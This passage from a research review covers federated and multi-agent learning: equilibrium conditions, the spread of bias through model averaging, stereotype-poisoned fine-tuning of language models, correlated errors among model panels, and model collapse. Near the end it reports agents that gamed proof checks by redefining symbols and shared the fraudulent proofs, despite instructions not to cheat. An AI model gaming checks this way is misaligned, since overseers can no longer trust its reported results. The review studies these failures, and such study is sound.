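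They require two conditions. One is observability, which means that the agents' combined observations must carry information about the hidden state. Let $b$ and $b'$ be two probability distributions over the hidden states, and $\mathbb{O}^\top b$ and $\mathbb{O}^\top b'$ the distributions of combined observations that they lead to. For some $\omega > 0$, the condition is

$$\left\| \mathbb{O}^\top b - \mathbb{O}^\top b' \right\|_1 \ge \omega \left\| b - b' \right\|_1.$$

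A sensor that shows the true state with probability $\omega$ and a random state otherwise is good enough, and no single agent needs to have one. In the transfusion example, neither agent could tell from one blood type whether donor and recipient matched, but the two observations together were enough to tell.

The other condition is that the agents share enough of their history. Liu and Zhang give five arrangements that work.

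| Arrangement | What stays private |
|---|---|
| Everyone shares everything at once | Nothing |
| Everyone shares everything one step late | Each agent's newest observation |
| Agent 1 shares at once, agent 2 one step late | Agent 2's newest observation |
| Only agent 1 influences the state and shares at once, while agent 2 shares with a fixed delay | Agent 2's recent observations |
| No agent influences the state, and all share with a fixed delay | Each agent's recent observations |

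If either condition is missing, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This is true even if all the agents have the same goal.

When both conditions hold, the agents can plan from their common information. They all know it, so they can all work out the same plan, which gives each agent a rule for choosing an action from its private information. But the number of possible histories grows quickly. Two agents, each with two actions and two possible observations, have 16 combinations per step. By the tenth step there are at least $16^9$, or about 69 billion, combinations of common and private information to consider. Liu and Zhang therefore keep only recent common information. Under observability this loses little, because recent observations already provide most of what older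 ones could add about the current state.

The time and the number of samples are then at most on the order of

$$(AO)^{C\omega^{-4}\log\frac{SHO}{\omega\varepsilon}},$$

where $A$ and $O$ count the combinations of all agents' actions and observations, $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ the permitted error and $C$ a constant. This is quasi-polynomial in the size of the problem, so it grows faster than any fixed power but much more slowly than an exponential. It is still enormous in practice. The factor $\omega^{-4}$ in the exponent is 16 at $\omega = 0.5$ and 10,000 at $\omega = 0.1$, and ten agents with four actions each already have about a million joint actions.

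An equilibrium can also be a poor outcome. If it takes two hunters to catch a large animal and both are chasing a small one, neither gains by going after the large one alone. Finding the best joint policy requires further assumptions, because one step of the calculation is NP-hard even for two agents. Four of the five arrangements make it possible to find that policy, but two of them do so only if the team's reward is a sum of separate terms for each agent's action. When everyone shares one step late, the guarantee also requires each agent to have its own part of the state and its own reward, neither of which the others can influence, so the agents have little to coordinate.

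### Copying others after bad luck

Agents that see each other's choices can also help each other without sharing observations or rewards. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (Toyokawa and Gaissmaier, 2022) studied this with a safe option that always pays 1 and a risky one that pays 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Many learners come to avoid the risky option, even though it is better in the long run.

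After each choice, a learner moves its estimate $Q$ for that option a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the payoff. It then picks the risky option with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\beta Q_r}}{e^{\beta Q_r} + e^{\beta Q_s}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours the option that looks better. Take $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 7$, and suppose both estimates are correct. The learner picks the risky option 97% of the time. After one payoff of 0, this falls to 15%, and after another to 1.2%. If the learner had been lucky instead, it would have kept choosing the risky option and soon corrected its estimate. An underestimate lasts much longer because the learner stops collecting the data that would correct it. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. In this task, learners end up preferring the safe option if $\alpha(\beta+1) > 2$, and here the value is 4.

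Now let the learner copy others with weight $\sigma$. If $N_r$ members of the group chose the risky option in the last round and $N_s$ the safe one, the new probability is approximately

$$(1-\sigma)\,p + \sigma\,\frac{N_r^\theta}{N_r^\theta + N_s^\theta}.$$

When $\theta$ is above 1, the majority has influence out of proportion to its size. Suppose $\sigma = 0.3$, $\theta = 2$ and three of ten members chose the risky option. The unlucky learner's probability of choosing it rises from 1.2% to 5.5%, even though the other seven chose the safe option. The learner then tries the risky option about once in 18 rounds instead of once in 80, which gives it more chances to find out that it was wrong about that option. As more members return to the risky option, copying further raises the probability of choosing it, and a risk-taking majority can form.

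Copying instead makes the learner less likely to choose the risky option when the group avoids it more strongly than the learner does. If the learner would choose it 15% of the time without copying, and only one of ten members chose it in the last round, copying lowers the probability to 11%.

Copying is therefore dangerous when agents tend strongly to follow the majority. When both $\sigma$ and $\theta$ are large, a simplified model of the group has two stable outcomes, and a group that starts out mostly choosing the safe option continues to do so. With $\theta = 2$ and a moderate $\sigma$, the group escapes from any starting point if at least about 70% of those who try the risky option form a good impression of it. In simulated groups of five, members with a low learning rate, who were less prone to the hot stove effect, did slightly worse than they would have alone, and worse still when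 most of the others were prone to it.

Toyokawa and Gaissmaier also tested 585 people online, 185 alone and 400 in groups of two to eight. Simulations fitted to their choices predicted more risk-taking in groups when the risky option was better. But the increase was modest, and the majority did not often switch completely to the best option. People gave copying an average weight of only about 10%, and most learned slowly enough to be in little danger from the hot stove effect.

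Those who relied more on copying took more risks in all four versions of the task, including one in which the risky option paid less on average. Seeing the others' payoffs would not necessarily prevent this. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier cite earlier work in which copying the most successful members of a group encouraged risk-taking whether or not it was profitable, because some risk-takers had succeeded only by luck.

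## How does one group's bias reach others through a shared model?

In federated averaging, each agent replaces its model with an average of everyone's. If some agents' data lead their models to favour men, the average may favour men too. If it does, agents whose own models treated both sexes alike will receive a model that favours men. Chang and Shokri were the first to study in detail whether and how this happens.

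### Fairness gaps before and after pooling

Chang and Shokri's main data come from the US census. The agents are the 50 states and Puerto Rico, each with 1,000 training records and 2,000 test records. A small neural network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance, or has a job. For each prediction, they measured the fairness gap between the sexes and between nine racial groups, which makes six tasks. They added a seventh with CelebA, a collection of 200,000 celebrity photographs, in which the model predicts whether a person is young.

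The table gives averages over all agents and five training runs. Each cell lists the standalone, centralized and shared models, in that order.

| Task and groups | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, race | 0.738 / 0.787 / 0.785 | 0.506 / 0.478 / 0.514 | 0.321 / 0.307 / 0.322 |
| Income, sex | 0.738 / 0.787 / 0.785 | 0.146 / 0.177 / 0.198 | 0.167 / 0.203 / 0.217 |
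| Health insurance, race | 0.683 / 0.714 / 0.709 | 0.226 / 0.170 / 0.161 | 0.108 / 0.079 / 0.072 |
| Health insurance, sex | 0.683 / 0.714 / 0.709 | 0.042 / 0.034 / 0.029 | 0.019 / 0.015 / 0.013 |
| Employment, race | 0.759 / 0.824 / 0.823 | 0.374 / 0.243 / 0.237 | 0.287 / 0.240 / 0.241 |
| Employment, sex | 0.759 / 0.824 / 0.823 | 0.092 / 0.059 / 0.059 | 0.054 / 0.040 / 0.038 |
| Age in photographs, sex | 0.812 / 0.852 / 0.863 | 0.219 / 0.222 / 0.264 | 0.226 / 0.223 / 0.238 |

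Pooling made the models more accurate in all seven tasks and narrowed the gap in four. It widened the gap in the other three, but for income and race the equalized odds gap grew by only 0.008, less than the variation between training runs. Pooling did clear harm in two tasks, the one using photographs and the one on income and sex, where the equalized odds gap rose from 0.146 to 0.198.

The racial gaps are large partly because the measure uses the largest gap between any two of nine groups, and some of these groups are tiny in some states. If only ten members of a group in a state's test set have high incomes, changing the prediction for one of them shifts that group's rate by 10 percentage points.

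For income and sex, the shared gap is 0.052 wider than the standalone gap. More than half of that increase came with the other states' data, since the centralized gap is 0.031 wider than the standalone one. Averaging added the remaining 0.021, which is the only part that supports Chang and Shokri's view that the pooling algorithm caused the added bias. This split is uncertain, because the centralized gap varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.030.

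In the photograph task, almost all of the increase came from averaging. However, Chang and Shokri had divided the photographs among the agents at random, so all the agents had about the same mix, and there was no separate group of biased agents whose bias could have spread. In the health and employment tasks, averaging added essentially nothing. The states' data were also more alike in those two tasks than in the income task. This fits the idea that differences between agents cause the harm, but three census tasks are too few to establish it.

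Four other pooling algorithms produced nearly the same gap for income and sex, between 0.199 and 0.203. A fifth, SCAFFOLD, which corrects for client drift, had a gap of only 0.099, but its accuracy of 0.695 was worse than the standalone models'. It ran with the same learning rate as federated averaging, and that rate may not have suited it. Tertulino and colleagues found that SCAFFOLD's best learning rate differed a hundredfold between two hospital databases, and that SCAFFOLD, once tuned, was the most accurate of their seven algorithms. Nobody knows whether a well-tuned SCAFFOLD would have removed the part of the gap due to averaging in the census data.

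### How the bias travels

Sex was one of the inputs in the census data, so a model could use it directly. Suppose a simplified model predicts high income with a single weight on "male". The best weight is 1 for one agent's data and 0.1 for each of four other agents' data, and in every round, local training moves the weight at each agent a quarter of the way towards that agent's best weight. The shared weight settles at 0.28. From there, local training raises it to 0.46 at the biased agent and lowers it to 0.235 at the other four. These five weights average 0.28 again.

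Chang and Shokri saw this pattern in their experiment. They define an agent's bias as the fairness gap of its standalone model. In the least biased state, local training narrowed the shared model's gap and the next averaging widened it again. In the most biased state, local training widened the gap and averaging narrowed it.

To find out which agents were responsible, they recalculated each average with one agent left out. Let $\theta_t$ be the shared model after round $t$, $\theta_{t,-i}$ the same average without agent $i$, and $\Delta(\theta, D_j)$ the fairness gap of a model on agent $j$'s cases. The influence of agent $i$ on agent $j$ over $T$ rounds is

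$$I_{i,j} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ \Delta(\theta_{t,-i}, D_j) - \Delta(\theta_t, D_j) \right].$$

A positive value means that agent $i$'s updates made the shared model fairer for agent $j$. In the example, suppose the gap equals the weight. Leaving out the biased agent lowers the gap from 0.28 to 0.235, so the biased agent's influence in this round is −0.045. Leaving out one of the other four instead raises the gap to 0.291, an influence of +0.011.

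For income, the more biased a state was on its own, the more harmful its average influence on fairness. The least biased states had the most beneficial influence. Both effects accumulated throughout training.

The influence measure is good for ranking agents, but it doesn't give the size of an agent's effect. It removes an agent from one average at a time, after the agent has already shaped the model in earlier rounds. In the example, removing the biased agent from one average lowers the weight to 0.235, but the weight would fall to 0.1 if the agent had never taken part. Summing the measure over 100 rounds would give −4.5, which is impossible because no fairness gap can exceed 1. Measuring the full effect would require training again without the agent.

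Chang and Shokri then used integrated gradients to examine what the models had learned. This method gradually changes a reference person's features into those of a real person and credits each feature with the change in the prediction that it causes. The reference person had the opposite sex and average values for most other features. Being male raised the predicted chance of a high income and being female lowered it, while the other features contributed about equally for both sexes. The gap therefore came mainly from the models' direct use of sex, and very little from differences between men and women in the other features.

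The shared model relied on sex less than the most biased state's standalone model did, but more than the centralized model did. This reliance grew during standalone training in that state and shrank during centralized training. In the shared model, it barely changed after 100 rounds. One possible reason is that a single pass through the data gave the centralized model about 50 times as many training steps, and so more chances to learn better predictors than sex. The shared and centralized models still ended up almost equally accurate.

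### A few weights hold most of the bias

Of the network's 1,792 parameters, 104 act directly on the input for sex. Local training in the most biased state enlarged these weights relative to the rest of the first layer, while local training in the least biased state shrank them. Averaging the local models then passed the combined effect of these changes to every state.

Chang and Shokri tested the role of these weights by rescaling them in the finished model. Multiplying them by 0.1 cut the equalized odds gap between the sexes from 0.198 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy only from 0.785 to 0.779. Multiplying them by 10 raised the gap to 0.96 and lowered accuracy to 0.67. Rescaling the other weights in the first layer, as a control, had little effect on the gap.

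This is strong evidence of where the bias is in the finished model, but it doesn't show which agents put it there. Shrinking the same weights would presumably help a standalone model too.

The result also depends on sex being an input. Without it, a model can use correlated features, such as a postcode that indicates a person's likely race. The bias might then be spread over many weights that also contribute to legitimate predictions, and shrinking them could reduce accuracy much more. Chang and Shokri leave this case to future work.

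In another of their tests, each state reweighted its records by sex and income before training, to stop its own model from favouring one sex. The averaging step stayed the same, but the gap between the sexes fell from 0.198 to 0.045, with an accuracy of 0.781. Averaging evidently doesn't create a large gap when the local updates are no longer biased. The correction didn't reduce the racial gap, which was 0.514 before and 0.521 after.

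### A correlation that is partly built in

Across the 51 agents in the income task, a state's standalone gap correlated strongly with how pooling changed its fairness. States with a large gap tended to gain fairness, while those with a small gap tended to lose it. In each version of the comparison, chance alone would produce such a correlation less than once in 10,000 times.

However, the benefit of pooling is defined as the standalone gap minus the shared gap, so the standalone gap appears on both sides of the comparison. Let $s$ be an agent's standalone gap and $g$ its gap under the shared model. If the two were completely unrelated and varied equally between agents, the correlation would still be

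$$\operatorname{corr}(s,\, s-g) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma \cdot \sqrt{2}\,\sigma} \approx 0.71.$$

With 51 agents, a correlation of 0.71 easily passes the 1-in-10,000 test. But a model trained on another country's data could produce the same correlation, even though no state's bias would have reached any other. Noise also contributes, because with only 1,000 training records, some states' standalone models will be unusually biased by chance, and almost any replacement will look like an improvement.

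The fairer states' losses are real and matter to the people who live there, but the correlation can't establish that the more biased states caused them.

The influence measure doesn't have this weakness because it compares two separate measurements, a state's standalone gap and the effect of that state's updates on the shared model. The changes during local training and the growth of the weights on sex also don't depend on how the benefit is defined. Together, these results are good evidence that bias spread between states in the income task.

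A more direct test would be to change the data of a few agents and train again. Chang and Shokri came close to this with the photographs. In one version, half of the agents received 80% of the pictures of older women, and in another, a single agent received half of those pictures. But they judged the outcome by the same correlation between standalone gap and benefit.

### Mixed results from medical data

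Chang and Shokri also tested pooling on photographs of skin lesions from four medical centres. The model did not receive sex as an input, and they measured the difference in accuracy between men and women. Federated averaging widened this gap at all four centres, for example from 0.060 to 0.130 at the third, but it also lowered accuracy at every centre, by 18 percentage points at the fourth. Accuracy also varied widely between runs, which shows that training was unstable. A model that has failed to learn its task may treat groups unequally for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that one centre's bias reached the others.

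*FairFML* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used 7,425 cardiac arrest cases from a North American registry to predict which patients would leave hospital in good neurological condition, again without sex as an input. It split the cases into four simulated sites twice, once so that the sites differed in racial composition and once in age. The table gives the average gaps between men and women.

| Sites differ in | Measure | Standalone | Centralized | Shared |
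|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Demographic parity | 0.086 | 0.107 | 0.100 |
| Race | Equalized odds | 0.135 | 0.123 | 0.119 |
| Age | Demographic parity | 0.112 | 0.114 | 0.115 |
| Age | Equalized odds | 0.118 | 0.126 | 0.123 |

Pooling widened three of these gaps and narrowed one, each by less than 0.02. Where the sites differed in age, the pattern across sites was the reverse of the one in the census data. Pooling widened the gap in demographic parity at the two sites with the largest standalone gaps, from 0.188 to 0.209 and from 0.118 to 0.141, and narrowed it at the other two.

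Four sites are too few to overturn a pattern found in 51, and some of the rates are based on very few patients. At one site, the equalized odds gap fell from 0.308 to 0.197, but its test set included only about 60 patients with a good outcome. If 25 of them were women, one patient would change the women's rate by 4 percentage points. The sites also came from one registry and had nearly equal shares of men, so there was little reason to expect their models to differ in how they treated women. There may therefore have been no bias for one site to spread to the others.

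More recent hospital studies have found differences in performance between patient groups but little sign that averaging causes them. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* compared three federated models with a centralized one at two centres. The federated models' performance in predicting sepsis and blood clots differed significantly between men and women at both centres, but all four models had similar patterns of performance across groups defined by sex, race and age.

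In the 49-hospital federation of Tertulino and colleagues, the best algorithm predicted deaths about equally well for both sexes. It did worse for older patients, with a ROC-AUC of 0.788 for those aged 65 or over and 0.839 for younger ones. Across racial and ethnic groups, the score ranged from 0.800 to 0.846. The study had no standalone models for comparison, so we can't tell whether pooling widened or narrowed these differences.

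*FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which compared federated methods on eye scans and chest X-rays, has the same limitation. On the eye scans, federated averaging detected glaucoma at rates that differed between racial groups by roughly 20 percentage points at some sites. Because the comparison covers only federated methods, the gap could come from the local data, the shared model or both.

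Tertulino and colleagues suggest that local errors can also spread when hospitals try to correct unbalanced labels. In one test, each hospital added synthetic death records, generated by an algorithm from its few real ones, and this lowered ROC-AUC by about 0.019 on average. The researchers suspect that the synthetic records repeated peculiarities of the real ones and that averaging spread these to every hospital. But when they generated synthetic death records from the pooled data and trained a centralized model, its ROC-AUC fell from 0.817 to 0.769, so synthetic records can lower ROC-AUC at least as much without any averaging.

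### Language models trained on stereotypes

Researchers can directly observe how biased agents affect a shared model by choosing which agents are biased. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, using three agents that jointly trained four small language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Clean agents trained on ordinary instructions and answers, while biased agents trained on answers full of stereotypes about gender, race, religion and other characteristics.

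One of their tests, CrowS-Pairs, consists of pairs of sentences, and one sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype. An unbiased model should prefer the stereotyped sentence half of the time, so the score is the deviation from 50%. A model that prefers it in 68% of pairs scores 18. The table gives the scores after federated averaging.

| Model | Before training | No biased agent | One | Two | Three |
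|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 19.72 | 18.24 | 21.06 | 19.83 | 20.29 |
| Mistral | 18.91 | 17.75 | 19.79 | 18.89 | 18.87 |
| Phi 3 | 17.04 | 16.67 | 18.82 | 18.19 | 17.51 |
| Gemma 2 | 15.46 | 14.35 | 17.52 | 16.89 | 17.31 |

Replacing one of the three clean agents with a biased one raised the deviation by 2.0 to 3.2 points in all four models, so the two remaining clean agents received a more biased model than they would have in a clean federation. The census study could only infer this kind of spread.

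The rest of the table is harder to explain, because in all four models the deviation was highest with only one biased agent. If averaging simply diluted the stereotypes, the deviation would have been highest with three. Zhao and colleagues also used two other pooling algorithms, FedAdam and FedProx. Across the three algorithms, a single biased agent gave the highest deviation in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and algorithm.

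Zhao and colleagues suggest that conflicting examples confuse the model, so clean data do not offset the stereotypes. Alternatively, training only on stereotyped answers may make a model worse at language in general. A model that chose sentences at random would have a deviation of 0, so a model that loses language ability can appear less biased. The results include no separate test of language ability that could settle this.

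Some results raise doubts about the score. With FedAdam and three biased agents, the deviations for LLaMA 3 and Mistral fell slightly from their levels before training, to 19.54 and 18.33, even though training only on stereotypes seems unlikely to make a model less stereotyped.

The differences are also small. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied. For LLaMA 3, the difference between one and three biased agents is 0.77 points, which could easily be chance. All four models show the same order, which makes chance less likely, but they share the same training data and test sentences, so a peculiarity of either would affect them all.

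The paper's tables don't fit well with its conclusion that FedAdam spreads the least bias. FedAdam gave the lowest deviations in most settings, but largely because it removed more of the original bias when all the agents were clean. In Phi 3, one biased agent raised the deviation from 13.12 to 18.03 with FedAdam, an increase of 4.9 points, compared with 2.2 for federated averaging. The increase was larger with FedAdam in three of the four models.

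The other conclusion is that bias is worse when every agent holds a mix of clean and biased data than when some agents hold only biased data and others only clean data. With FedAdam, the mix gave the lower deviation in all eight comparisons.

### Why nobody may notice

Oh and Bui argue that failures of this kind can easily stay hidden when agents adapt a foundation model, a large pre-trained model that serves many purposes. They describe six "silent failures", two of which concern unequal treatment. Let $M(F, g)$ be the performance of model $F$ for group $g$. The first failure, amplified bias, occurs when the difference between two demographic groups is larger in the shared model than in the original one:

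$$\left| M(F_{\text{shared}}, g_a) - M(F_{\text{shared}}, g_b) \right| > \left| M(F_{\text{original}}, g_a) - M(F_{\text{original}}, g_b) \right|$$

Here, the change in bias is measured against the original model rather than a standalone one. Comparing Zhao and colleagues' deviations in the same way shows that federated averaging with one biased agent increased LLaMA 3's bias by 1.3 points, while a clean federation reduced it by 1.5.

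The second failure, fairness collapse, is a sharp rise in the standard deviation of performance across agents. Suppose the original model is 80% accurate for each of four agents, and the shared model is 95% accurate for three of them and 75% accurate for the fourth. Average accuracy rises by 10 points, but the fourth agent's falls by 5 points and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 8.7 points.

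The other four failures are overconfidence, a loss of general abilities or safe behaviour during local training, poor performance outside an agent's own field, and a gradual loss of safe behaviour over many rounds. The last is easy to miss because each round starts from the previous shared model, so losses too small to notice in any one round can add up.

As with rare classes, a good overall score can hide harm to a small group of users, and privacy protection makes the cause harder to trace. Many federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic procedure that shows the server the sum of the agents' updates but no individual update. The server then can't calculate Chang and Shokri's influence measure, which requires the average with each agent left out in turn. It also can't easily give biased agents less weight, as Zhao and colleagues propose, or recognise an agent that deliberately attacks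 fairness.

Oh and Bui reviewed twelve benchmarks, and none of the six for federated learning directly measures amplified bias. Three of the six for centralized models do, but they assume more access to the model than a federation may allow. Oh and Bui's ratings of the benchmarks involve some judgement. They also report no training experiments of their own, so their review identifies risks but doesn't show how common those risks are.

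Oh and Bui also suggest that agents with opposite biases can produce a shared model more biased than any of their individual models. This can't happen in the simplified model with one weight, because an average never lies outside the range of the values averaged. It could happen with neural networks, because their predictions don't change in proportion to their parameters.

An agent can still compare the shared model with its standalone model on its own cases if it records the sensitive attribute, but it needs many cases. With 100 men and 100 women who have the same true label, the difference between their rates of favourable predictions has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, which is more than the increase in the gap between the sexes that Chang and Shokri found for income.

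## Do errors spread when agents learn from each other's outputs?

Agents can influence one another without sharing model parameters, by exchanging answers, labels or examples of behaviour. Whether this corrects errors or spreads them depends largely on whether the agents make the same mistakes.

Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

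$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

If three agents are each right 70% of the time and all err on the same questions, their majority answer is also right only 70% of the time. The majority can also do worse than its members. Over 100 questions, the three agents give 90 wrong answers in total. If two agents make the same mistake each time and the third is right, the majority is wrong on 45 questions, compared with 30 for each agent. If the agents then train on the majority's answers, the agent that was right on each of those questions learns the mistake of the other two.

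### How many independent opinions does a panel hold?

The errors of language models are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation $\phi$ between two models' errors was 0.391. The number of independent voters that $k$ such models are worth is

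$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

This is the formula for hospitals with partly shared errors, rearranged to count voters. Even an unlimited number of models with this correlation would count as only 2.6 independent votes.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. A simulation with the same error rates but independent errors predicted about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these items are ambiguous, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The gap between the panel's accuracy and the simulation's was smaller on two other datasets, at 14.0 and 7.6 percentage points, but the best single model beat the panel on both.

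Voting cannot help when every agent gets a question wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17. Any method that picks one of the models' answers can therefore score at most about 95% on this set. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted fewer than half as many of these shared failures, so pairwise correlations can make a group look more diverse than it is.

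### Training on the group's vote

Reinforcement Learning from Coevolutionary Collective Feedback, or RLCCF, turns such a vote into a training signal. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd*, applied it to four language models from different developers and 700 mathematics problems without answers. Each model makes 16 attempts at a problem. Its self-consistency $SC_n$ is the share of attempts that give its most common answer. If $c_n(a)$ is the number of times model $n$ gives answer $a$, the group's label is

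$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_n SC_n\, c_n(a).$$

Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise, and each model updates its own parameters to increase its reward.

The weights let one confident model outvote the others. Suppose one model answers "12" in 14 of 16 attempts, while each of the other three answers "15" in six attempts and spreads the rest over other answers. A plain count favours "15" by 18 to 14. With weights of 0.875 for the first model and 0.375 for each of the others, "12" wins by 12.25 to 6.75. This weighting is often sensible, because models in the team's tests were more accurate on problems where they were more consistent. But if the confident model is wrong, all four models train towards its error.

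The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four mathematics benchmarks. In the third column, each model trained on a vote among its own attempts only, with the same total number of attempts per label.

| Model | Before training | Own vote | Group's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 40.3 | 40.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 33.0 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
| InternLM3-8B | 34.5 | 39.7 | 39.8 |
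| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 23.7 | 24.0 | 25.5 |
| Majority of all four | 48.7 | 48.1 | 50.9 |

Three of the four models made most of their improvement without help from the others. The group's labels mattered more for the majority vote, which rose by 2.2 points when the models trained on them and fell slightly when they trained on separate votes.

To explain why the vote should be right, Yuan and colleagues treat each answer as a point in space, equal to the truth plus the model's bias $\varepsilon_n$ plus noise. They assume that the biases are independent and have mean zero, so that

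$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \varepsilon_n \to 0$$

as the number of models $N$ grows. With only four models, the typical average bias would still be half as large as one model's. If all the biases contain a common part $c$, the average approaches $c$ instead of zero, as it did when all ten analysers read too high.

Yuan and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that the models have different developers, architectures and training data, though the evidence is against them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same developer or architecture agree more often when both are wrong, but that accurate models also tend to share errors.

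Differences between developers may also matter less than they seem to. Suppose two models judge false claims and accept a fraction $p_1$ and $p_2$ of them, with correlation $\rho$ between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share that both accept as

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

One study compared 15 models using classifiers that read each model's internal activations. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, that change would reduce the share of false claims both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping $\rho$ at 0.36 but halving one model's error rate would reduce it to 6.3%. The measured share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier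 it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

RLCCF can still work on mathematics problems, probably because models that miss the one right answer often give different wrong answers, which split the vote. On a yes-or-no question, all the models that are wrong give the same answer. Training also rewards agreement, so biases that were independent at the start may not stay independent.

### Trusting agents that agree

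Agents can also decide separately whom to believe. Fan, Mendler-Dünner and Jaggi (2023), in *Collaborative Learning via Prediction Consensus*, gave each agent its own labelled data and a shared set of unlabelled cases. In every round, the agents exchange predictions for the shared cases. Agent $i$ then labels these cases with a weighted average of all the predictions,

$$\psi_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\hat y_j,$$

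and trains on its own data and the new labels together. The weight $w_{ij}$ is its trust in agent $j$. It depends on how closely $j$'s predictions match $i$'s own, and cases on which $i$ is confident count for more.

Fan and colleagues proved that the agents end up agreeing on the shared cases if every trust weight stays positive, the models are flexible enough to fit all the labels, and the relationship between features and labels is the same for every agent. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the answers they agree on are correct.

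In one test, ten agents learned to classify small photographs, and two of them had entirely false training labels. The eight sound agents averaged 47.0% accuracy when they learned alone, 59.6% when they pooled knowledge with equal trust in every agent, and 60.8% when they updated their trust weights in every round. Most of the gain came from pooling. When all ten agents were sound, equal trust did slightly better than updated weights, at 61.8% against 61.2%.

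The trust weights worked here because the faulty agents were in the minority. Suppose two agents give a patient a 90% chance of being ill and a third gives 10%. If they base trust on this case alone, each of the first two gives the third only 10% of its trust, and their label becomes 82%, compared with 63% under equal trust. The higher figure is an improvement if the majority is right. But if only the third agent has a working analyser, the method gives little weight to the one agent that could have corrected the others. Each agent's labelled data offer some protection, since an agent with accurate labels can't fit a false consensus without making errors on its own cases.

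### Models that train on each other's data

Errors can also build up over many rounds, even when no agent starts with a bias. In the line of predictors discussed earlier, every agent trained on true outcomes. Suppose instead that a model estimates an average from $n$ real measurements, generates $n$ artificial ones from its estimate, estimates the average again from those, and so on. Each round adds new sampling error, and no new real data corrects it. If the measurements have variance $s^2$, the estimate's variance after $t$ rounds is $(t+1)s^2/n$. After 50 rounds, the variance is 51 times that of the first estimate, which used real data.

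A steady supply of real data stops this growth. If a fraction $p$ of the data in every round is real, the variance follows

$$v_t = (1-p)^2\, v_{t-1} + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

and settles at $\frac{s^2}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{1-(1-p)^2}$. With 10% real data, it never exceeds 5.3 times the variance of an estimate from real data alone. With 50%, the limit is 1.33 times.

Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, extended this analysis to networks. An arrow from one model to another means that the second trains on the first one's output. A stable source is either real data or a model that no longer changes. By their definition, a model collapses if its error grows without limit relative to that of the same model trained on equally many real samples. Under their assumptions, this happens to every model that no stable source can reach along the arrows,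 to every model that learns from such a model, directly or through others, and to no other model.

Letting one more model learn from another can therefore destabilise a whole network. In one simulation, a model that had trained once on real data and then stayed fixed supplied data to four others. After 50 rounds, every model's error was less than five times that of training on real data. The researchers then let the fixed model learn from one of the four. These two formed a loop with no input from a stable source, and the largest error rose to more than 80 times that of training on real data. One of the other models received real data in every round, but it collapsed too because it learned from the loop.

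Collapse in this sense can be slow. If a model gets 90% of its data from the real world and 10% from a second model that trains only on its own outputs, 1% of the second model's variance is passed on to the first. After 50 rounds, the first model's variance is only about 1.5 times what it would be with real data alone.

The theory covers random error, because it assumes that all the models are learning the same population and can represent it. A stable source can still be inaccurate. If the only source is an analyser that reads 3 g/L too high, the models that depend on it will also settle around 3 g/L too high.

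### Sharing lessons

Language model agents can learn from each other without training if they write down what worked. *FedAgentKE* (Li, Bai and Song, 2026) builds a shared store of these lessons. After a task, an agent condenses its record into a short lesson with a description of the task, a procedure and any corrections. A server groups similar lessons and keeps the one in each group that scores best for usefulness and how well it transfers to other agents. Agents facing a new task retrieve the most similar lessons and adapt them to their own tools.

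After two rounds of sharing, one type of agent's success rate on a set of software repairs rose from 27.0% to 42.7%, and another's rose from 29.3% to 44.7%. The baseline agents shared nothing, and the main results include no agents that stored only their own lessons, so some of the gain may come from taking notes rather than from pooling them. The experiments also didn't test what happens when a lesson is wrong.

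A shared store that keeps every successful result will also keep those obtained by cheating. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

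It is hard to tell from such incidents how much the agents influenced each other. In another case, agents used a shared message board, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### One accepted cheat

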